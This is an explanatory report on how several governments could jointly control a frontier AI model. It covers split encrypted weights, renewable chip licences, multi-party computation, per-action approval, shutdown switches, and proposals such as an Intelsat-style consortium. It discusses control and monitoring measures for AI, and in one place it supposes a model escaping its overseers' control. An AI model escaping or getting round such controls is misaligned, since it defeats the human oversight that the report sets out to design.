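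Requiring more governments to renew also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each of three governments accidentally misses one weekly renewal in 100, independently of the others. If all three must renew, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is about 79 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent if any two are enough.

#### Rules that governments can change together

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system, in which each AI chip is sealed in an enclosure with a second processor that can inspect the data going in and out. This processor could enforce rules set by the chip's owner or by a group of states. It could also encrypt the weights so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. It would block the chip unless the owner installed an update regularly, for instance every three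 months. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys.

A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes allowing rule changes only when enough named parties approve, with different parties for different kinds of change. An update could also change who must approve later updates, so the partners would need to make that kind of update especially difficult. Otherwise, two of three governments could vote to remove the third and then do whatever it had been blocking.

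The governments would also need to trust the chips themselves. Another companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists joint designs, redundant designs and supervised production among possible approaches. Petrie's off-switch could include several types of circuit on one chip. If each government designed one type and the chip needed all of them, a secret weakness in one design would not unlock it. This would resemble the separate British and American keys for the Thor missiles. But each government could then stop the chip by itself.

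#### Limits of licences

Licences control chips, so the partners would still have to ensure that only licensed chips could decrypt the weights.

Even then, the designs may be too weak for partners that mistrust one another. Petrie mainly wants to stop a private group with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats an attack by a government as a more ambitious case. But partner governments would have a state's skills and might host the chips themselves. They would also need far fewer chips, since Asad and Grunseid ran their 229-billion-parameter model on four. A lock that makes large-scale cheating expensive could therefore fail to protect a single model.

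No government can buy these systems yet. Petrie's circuits would require new chips. Petrie and colleagues think some version of their sealed device is feasible, but that the first versions might have weaker security and simpler rules. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to use licences as a "pause button" for training dangerous models, but acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that software updates might add licences to existing chips, but says, when discussing location checks, that it is unclear whether those chips could protect their secret keys from a physical attack.

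Partners would also have to decide how far access should depend on renewal. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to give a state permanent, private use of a model without letting it copy or alter the model. Such access would have protected Anthropic's European customers from the order of June 2026. But it gives the user positive control by taking away the other governments' power to stop that use. A renewable licence preserves that power by denying the user positive control. Partners could combine the two by making routine uses permanent and dangerous ones renewable, if the device could reliably distinguish them.

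### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, each party holds only shares of the model's weights, and the parties compute with those shares without combining them. No chip therefore needs to hold the whole model.

Addition shows how this is possible. The shares of 7 were 10, 2 and 5. Suppose the governments share a second secret, 2, on the line 2 + x, so its shares are 3, 4 and 5. Each government adds its two shares, which gives 2, 6 and 10 modulo 11. A and B can recover the sum as before. The slope is 6 − 2 = 4, and one step back from A's result is 2 − 4 = −2, or 9 modulo 11. They have found the sum of 7 and 2 without either of them learning either number.

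Multiplying two shared secrets is harder because the parties have to exchange messages, and some other steps in a language model need many rounds of them. A large model requires billions of calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), so the delays quickly add up.

This method comes closest to split custody in continuous use. If the system needs every party, any government can withdraw consent by turning off its own server, which leaves the others without a usable copy of the model. Each government can also choose its own chips and write its own software, so they don't all have to trust the same manufacturer.

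The governments must still trust one another not to pool their shares. Under a two-of-three rule, any two could secretly rebuild the weights. Most existing systems also assume that the parties will follow the procedure, even if they try to learn what they can from it. Of the 62 systems reviewed by Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, 55 made this assumption and only four were designed to withstand a party that breaks the rules. These systems also protect a model only when it runs, not while a company is training it.

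#### How slow it is

According to Das and colleagues, the largest model that anyone had run under standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024. Tests of larger models relied on compromises, such as encrypting only part of a 70-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues estimated how long published systems would take to produce one token from larger models.

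| System | Parties | Measured, 7–13 billion parameters | Estimate, 70 billion | Estimate, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two, plus a dealer that prepares keys | 23–38 seconds | About 115 seconds | About 384 seconds |
| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours |

The systems ran on different equipment and make different security assumptions, so the table is not a ranking. SIGMA's times exclude the preparation of its keys, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes for each query to a 70-billion-parameter model. By these estimates, all the systems are far too slow for ordinary use. An unprotected model of that size produces a token in tens of milliseconds. PUMA would take some 45 hours to produce an answer of 100 tokens, or about a paragraph.

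*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) compares the two approaches and reports an overhead of less than 7 per cent for protected hardware and about five minutes per token for multi-party computation on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table's figure of 164 seconds is lower, but it excludes the time needed to process the user's question.

Researchers are still making these systems faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the time for one input to BERT-large, a much smaller language model, from about 4.0 seconds with SIGMA to 3.0 seconds, but still needed 37 gigabytes of key material for that input. Improvements of this size will not soon close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

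Adding governments makes the method slower still. In one set of tests in *Federated Inference* (2026), the calculation took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four. In another, the time rose from 466 to 1,811 milliseconds. The models were very small, and the times excluded network delay between countries.

For now, governments that want to share a large model have to use protected hardware and depend to some extent on its makers. Chrapek and colleagues also conclude that such hardware is the only practical way to protect a language model in use. Multi-party computation might still suit a small model that makes rare and important decisions, where waiting an hour for an answer would be acceptable.

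### Consent to load, to use and to act

Governments can require joint consent at three points, each of which calls for a different technical control.

| What the governments approve | How they enforce it | How often they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | They send key shares to a protected chip | At each start |
| A class of uses | They sign rules and renewable licences | Every few days or weeks |
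| Each action | They sign before the system may act | Possibly thousands of times an hour |

Consent to load the model is the easiest kind to arrange and is similar to unlocking a bomb. But the governments learn little from it about what will happen next.

To control a class of uses, the partners would sign a set of rules, and the protected chip would run only software that enforces them. A minor change to the rules might need only one partner's signature, while giving the model access to military networks might need every partner's. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a similar division within a single government. An expert board would have to approve training new models and expanding a system's permissions, but not the system's daily work.

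Approving each action would give governments the most detailed control, but they could not keep up. Suppose a system takes 5,000 actions an hour and an official needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour's actions would take 150,000 seconds, so each government would need about 42 officials on duty at all times.

Hiring more officials would not remove the delay if each action depends on the result of the last, because the system would still have to wait 30 seconds each time. It could then take at most 120 actions an hour, or 2.4 per cent of its normal pace, even if the governments all reviewed each action at the same time and never disagreed. Officials who had to review thousands of actions would probably start approving them out of habit.

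If a model took 5,000 actions an hour and classifiers like Anthropic's sent one in 1,000 to the governments, they would have five to consider each hour, which is manageable. But the governments would have to approve the classifiers as carefully as the model. It would be safer to require joint consent only for actions that are easy to identify, such as connecting to a new network or using a weapon.

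### Shared shutdown controls

Governments cannot examine every action beforehand, so they need a way to stop the system when something goes wrong. A shared shutdown control lets any one of them stop it.

One way for a government to withdraw consent is to send a signed stop order. Each government would have its own stop key, and the approved software would regularly check for a valid order. If it found one, it would stop answering requests and erase the decryption key from memory. This could take only seconds, but the host might block the order. Petrie similarly argues that an "off" signal might never reach chips in unknown places.

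An expiring licence still works if somebody cuts the connection, because the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. It is slower, however, because a government that decides to stop the system just after signing a seven-day licence might have to wait almost a week. Using both controls would give the partners a fast stop while the connection works and a slower one if it is cut. A government with part of the data centre on its territory could also turn off the power there. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to shutdown switches at all of the project's data centres.

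A stop order should not permanently damage the chips. If it did, a thief with one government's stop key could destroy a system that all the partners had paid for. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their sealed devices could permanently disable a chip if someone tampers with it, but they keep that mechanism separate so nobody can trigger it remotely.

None of these controls can undo an action the model has taken or stop a copy of it from running elsewhere. If the model has already sent an attack program to another network, turning the model off will not remove that program.

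The partners also have to agree on how to restart the model after one government stops it. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two could restart it by sending their key shares. But the first could immediately stop it again, so the software would need to limit repeated stop orders, and the partners would have to decide when new evidence justified another stop.

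## Proposals for AI projects governed by several states

Encrypted weights and stop orders can enforce an agreement between governments, but the governments first have to decide who gets a share of the key and how many shares are needed. In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published an unusually specific proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill. He tentatively favours an international project, led by democracies, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and more cheaply. He expects many of the details to be wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise than a vague one.

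### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

The model for the project is Intelsat, the consortium that, as Forethought notes, set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), member countries were shareholders whose voting power depended on how much they had invested and how much they used the system. A second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other countries gained power over time.

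The AI project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

The founders would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to train models several times larger than anyone would otherwise build. Members would agree not to train leading models for AI research outside the project. Under the draft treaty, this covers any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations that the project has not approved. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

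If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to the shutdown switches. Both measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI.

### Who could do what

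Decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the nine founders, so any six could do it and any four could prevent it. The six would not have to include the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of that size. The other eight founders would also have half of the data centres on their territory, so they might be able to run the model against American wishes, whereas no country that hosts American nuclear bombs today has comparable power over them.

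They would still be breaking the project's rules. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the principles it must follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Votes depend on equity, which the plan divides as follows:

- The United States has 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders have 15 per cent between them.
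- Countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the limits on training and don't attack members, receive 10 per cent.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision by itself. It could block any major decision, because everyone else together would have only 48 per cent, but it could not pass one alone. With all eight other founders it would have 67 per cent, which is barely enough. If one of them refused, it would probably need votes from countries outside the founding group.

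However, some of the equity would carry no votes, since companies and individuals would receive only profits. It is unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would carry votes. The plan ties votes to equity, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some of these countries would not be members. Any equity without votes would increase the American share of the vote.

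| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 52 ÷ 90 = 58% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 52 ÷ 67 = 78% | Yes |

The United States could reach two-thirds if companies bought nearly all of the equity for sale. The project would also sell this equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, so unless the unsold equity counted in some way, the American share would start above two-thirds and fall only as other countries bought in. One of the first major decisions would be which company builds the AI.

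The allies' legal veto would then depend entirely on the rule that six founders must agree. MacAskill includes this rule in the main plan, but the draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, an American government with 67.5 per cent of the votes could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This may be an oversight, as he describes the text as closer to work in progress.

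Enforcement is a problem under both versions. Acting against a member that breaks the agreement is a major decision, so the United States could use its votes to block action against itself. The other founders would have to rely on their parts of the weights and on the shutdown switches, because the United States could not override the use of either by a vote.

The plan does not say how many leaders it takes to use a switch, and the number matters. Suppose, as in the example for the Multilateral Force, that each of nine governments independently supports a justified action with probability 0.9. The chance that at least six would approve it is about 99 per cent. But if any one government could then shut the model down, the chance that all nine would leave it running is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent.

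Requiring six governments to agree to a shutdown would solve that problem, but the United States could then seize a data centre and keep it running with the support of only three allies. If any three governments could shut the model down, a justified action would continue about 95 per cent of the time, and the United States would need at least six allies to keep a seized data centre running.

### The plan compared with nuclear sharing

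The United States would give up much more under this plan than it does in NATO. If Belgium grounds its F-16s, the United States can use another aircraft or a submarine-launched missile. Under the AI plan, American companies could not train a rival model of the same size, so the allies' veto would cover the best AI available to the United States.

That is true only while the United States keeps its promise not to train such models. If it left, it would still have most of the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI computing capacity. Leaving would delay its work and might cut off its supply of chip-making equipment, so the veto would give the allies roughly as much leverage as the threat of that delay.

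The two arrangements also divide the parts differently. At Kleine Brogel, the United States has both the bomb and the code, and Belgium has the aircraft. In the AI plan, nine governments would each hold a part of the weights, and no single government could use the stored file. But a data centre needs a usable copy to run the model, and half of the data centres would be on American soil. If American troops seized them, the other founders would have to shut those data centres down before anyone disabled the switches or extracted the weights.

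The company that trains the model would probably be American too. Unless it trained the model inside protected hardware, it would have a complete copy, which the American government could order it to hand over. The allies' parts would then no longer protect anything.

The allies would still have a much stronger veto than NATO's host nations, because four founders could prevent anyone, including the United States, from using a newly encrypted model. They would depend on the switches to block the use of a model that was already running.

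### What other plans divide

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would leave the allies with far less power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. The allies would help pay for the project, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Some would contribute chips and the machines that make them, while Britain and Canada could provide researchers, and countries such as France could offer cheap energy. The training data centres would be in the United States, under American guard.

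Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies. The allies could negotiate terms before joining, object during the project and leave if they were unhappy. He compares this to the F-35 development programme. Countries joined that programme at different levels, which determined how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft.

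This is closer to NATO's consultation than to split custody. The allies' main leverage would be the threat to withdraw their money, people or chips, which would weaken once the project had what it needed. As part of a different agreement, Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it. He likens this to distributing a veto and presents it as a way to make smuggled chips useless.

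The allies might gain more after training. One option is to send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, much as an enrichment plant sends uranium to power stations. An ally with a copy could keep using the model during a dispute with Washington, giving it the positive control that Belgium does not have over a B61. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody copied the weights again or retrained the model to give it dangerous abilities.

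In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized countries pool their computing power, researchers and data without the United States or China. They project that by 2028 a leading training run could cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion, though they warn that these figures are unreliable. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

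The proposed partnership is meant to guarantee its members access to an advanced model, so that no foreign government can cut them off. The founding members would choose the voting rule and decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. Open release would guarantee access but end any joint control over use. The partnership would not give its members a veto over American AI, because the United States would contribute nothing that they could withhold.

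The partnership would also still depend on American chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the blueprint, estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing capacity in operation as the United States, and expect the gap to remain substantial until at least 2030. New methods can split a training run across data centres in several countries, but nobody has demonstrated the most attractive ones at the scale of the largest models.

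*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium open to rival states. The United States and China could help to start it, and every other country could join. The consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility at a neutral site, with its sensitive systems isolated from the internet. Members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else and would share the benefits of the consortium's work.

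A global ban of this kind would address the problem of substitute models better than any other plan, if governments could enforce it. But the members would own everything together, as in the Multilateral Force, so no government would hold a part that the others needed. The paper sets no voting rule and does not address whether the ban is politically feasible. A neutral site would make seizure by the United States or China harder, but the host country would have physical access to everything.

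| Plan | Members | What they divide or pool | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style project | Nine founders led by the United States, and later members | Parts of the encrypted weights, data centres, votes and profits | The United States for ordinary decisions; also six founders for major ones |
| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Costs, chips, researchers and energy | The United States, after consultation |
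| Partnership of mid-sized states | Countries other than the United States and China | Costs, computing power, researchers and data | The founders would choose a rule |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Potentially every country, including rivals | Support for one facility and its benefits | The consortium, by an unspecified rule |

Only the Intelsat-style project clearly meets the definition of split custody. The allied partnership leaves the United States in control of the decisive parts, and under the other two plans, the states mostly share the costs and results of a common system.

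### Why the United States might refuse a veto

The United States leads in AI and has little reason to let four allies block its best model. Kennedy and Johnson both insisted on an American veto in the Multilateral Force, even though American forces had plenty of other nuclear weapons if the allies blocked the use of that force. Under an Intelsat-style plan, by contrast, the United States would accept a restriction on its main AI system.

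MacAskill suggests that the allies could offer to share the cost, provide researchers and give the project priority for scarce chips. He says they could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI products or ban their citizens from working on American projects. He recommends that they form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. The history of the Thor missiles gives this advice some support, because Britain obtained its key while the United States was still eager to find a base for them.

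He accepts that many of these threats look unlikely now, but argues that governments might behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first. Belfield is more doubtful about the allies' leverage. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, so they could lose their security in a serious confrontation over chips. He thinks the allies could threaten to build a joint project without the United States, but would much prefer to join an American one.

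MacAskill also argues that the plan would require little of the United States, which "still controls the vast majority of what happens". But a plan that requires less of the United States also restrains it less. If the founders dropped the six-founder rule, as the draft treaty does, to win American agreement, the United States might be able to run the project alone.

Even a government that accepts a veto may leave the agreement later. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes two recent cases. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors found that Iran kept complying for some time afterwards. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but without inspections neither could easily check that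 the other did.

Split weights offer somewhat better protection than those treaties did. If the United States left without having copied the project's latest model, it would have to train a replacement, which would give the allies some time to respond. But the allies would be in a weak position if they discovered that the United States had made a copy years earlier.

### Deadlock in an emergency

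A project that needs many governments' consent may fail to act when it should. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate controls on exports of arms and technology with military uses, decides by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its control lists, according to Wasil and colleagues. Such delays would be worse for AI, which changes much faster than most of the goods on those lists. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by funding, and concludes that each could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Mainly for this reason, he would leave the decision with the US government.

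The Intelsat-style plan avoids much of this problem by letting the American majority handle ordinary business. But deploying a model is a major decision, so if a hostile state attacked the members' computer networks, the founders would have to collect votes before using a new model that could repair the flaws.

On the figures used earlier, the main obstacle to a justified deployment would probably be a mistaken American refusal, not opposition from the other founders. At least six of nine independent governments would approve such a deployment 99 per cent of the time, but requiring the United States to be one of them lowers this to about 90 per cent. The calculation ignores the votes of countries outside the founding group and the time needed to consult everyone, either of which could make deadlock more likely.

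Members could decide some cases in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends detailed response plans for emergencies such as stolen model weights, threats of military action, the discovery of an unacceptable risk or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The founders of a joint project could include their consent in such plans, for example by letting the project use a new model to repair networks for three days after a major attack. Members would have to vote again to extend that use.

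Someone would still have to judge whether an event fitted the plan. NATO's Athens Guidelines left a similar judgment to the American president, who could decide there was no time for consultation. A joint AI project could require three founders to confirm the emergency, which would be quicker than a full vote and harder to abuse than a decision by one government.

The danger of deadlock also depends on the emergency. If the founders cannot agree to deploy a model, it stays switched off. This is the safer result if they suspect that the model is escaping their control, but it could leave them defenceless if a rival is attacking them with a similar model. A single voting rule for all deployments would treat both situations alike.

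### More members and more routes for theft

Every government that joins a project brings officials, engineers and buildings that a spy could target. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the American atomic bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield links these concerns to Fuchs, but adds that several Americans were also atomic spies. He thinks close allies of the United States could meet its security standards, because it already shares very sensitive intelligence with them. Many AI researchers would dislike those standards, which would include intrusive background checks, limits on travel and work in windowless rooms.

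Belfield would reduce the risk by keeping the training clusters in the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues would concentrate everything at one heavily guarded site. They suggest that many countries join the ban on outside training while only a few take part in the most sensitive research. A rival such as China might find that hard to accept, because it could be asked to stop its own leading projects without seeing inside the facility that replaced them.

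Dividing the weights among nine countries protects the stored file, because a thief would need parts from six of them, but it does not protect the usable copies in data centres around the world. The founders could reduce the risk of theft by putting all the data centres in one country, which would leave fewer places to guard, but that country could then take them over. Spreading the data centres across several countries prevents any one government from seizing everything, but gives thieves more places to try.

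As a compromise, the project could run its most capable model at only two or three sites, at least one of them outside the United States, with engineers from several founding countries at each. This would limit the routes for theft and make a secret takeover harder. Members would still have to trust each host to protect its site from outsiders, and the foreign engineers would have little chance of stopping the host's troops from seizing it.

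### Power in the hands of a coalition

An agreement that prevents one founder from misusing AI may do little for everyone else. The Intelsat-style project is meant to have a monopoly on AGI, at least temporarily. Countries outside it would get cheap but restricted access to its AI if they followed its rules on training, and would lose all trade in AI-related products if they did not. None of the founders would be from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

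MacAskill admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He thinks that a small group is more likely to reach an agreement and that the realistic alternative is control by the United States or its companies. He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and demand safeguards. Few democratic leaders want to rule as dictators, so the chance that most leaders in a coalition do is smaller than the chance that a single leader does.

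This argument is stronger for abuses within the coalition than for abuses against outsiders. The founders might check one another's ambitions and still agree to use their monopoly against a country they all disliked. Outsiders would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. They would hold none of the weights and could not shut down a data centre, so they would have to rely on that promise, much as Britain relied on the American promise about cruise missiles, but with less influence over the governments making it.

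The founders' judgments might not be independent, either. Several would depend on the United States for defence, and all would profit from the project. Belfield argues that open debate in several countries would lead to better decisions than the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project, but he worries about concentrating leading AI work in one place instead of four or so. He wants courts and the US Congress to oversee the project.

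Reserving some shares of the decryption key for outside countries would give them a real check. But each new holder could slow agreement and give spies another target, and a founder that had paid billions would probably object to giving a non-paying government a veto. The plan instead encourages countries to keep to minimum safety standards by offering those in good standing equity and other benefits.

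### Ownership by shareholders

Bostrom focuses on who owns AI companies and would keep AI development in them. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which would operate under the host country's laws. Some shares might carry more votes than others, and a limit of perhaps 20 per cent could stop any one country from buying too much. Countries would not need to negotiate a treaty or raise the money for a new state project before starting.

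Property rights are supposed to provide the main protection. If influential people in many countries own part of a company, they have a reason to oppose a government that tries to seize it. Bostrom thinks this protection may be more reliable than a new international body with untested rules. He also expects foreign rivals to feel less pressure to race if they can buy a share of the profits, although he accepts that China would probably continue its own projects for now.

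Bostrom argues that share ownership would also spread the gains more widely than an American state project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and they measure ownership rather than who can decide how to use the AI. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

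Shares would be a weak substitute for custody for a foreign government. The host government could still decide which models a company may release and whether foreigners may use them. American authorities can also cap foreign ownership of sensitive companies and restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to nationalise the company, and suggests putting some data centres abroad to make seizure less attractive.

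Bostrom also sketches a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. In his example, any two-thirds of the countries could halt the data centres by withholding their messages. With nine countries, it would take six to halt them, and messages from any four would keep them running. In the Intelsat-style plan, four founders could block decryption. Bostrom's safeguard gives a minority much less power, because it is meant to protect investors from expropriation and he does not want one country to be able to stop an American project.

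His model would be easier to introduce than the Intelsat-style plan, since several AI companies already sell shares or have publicly traded owners. But shares would not have kept Anthropic's foreign customers connected in June 2026. Wealthy and well-connected shareholders might have successfully lobbied the US government to withdraw its order sooner, but a shareholders' vote could not have overruled it.
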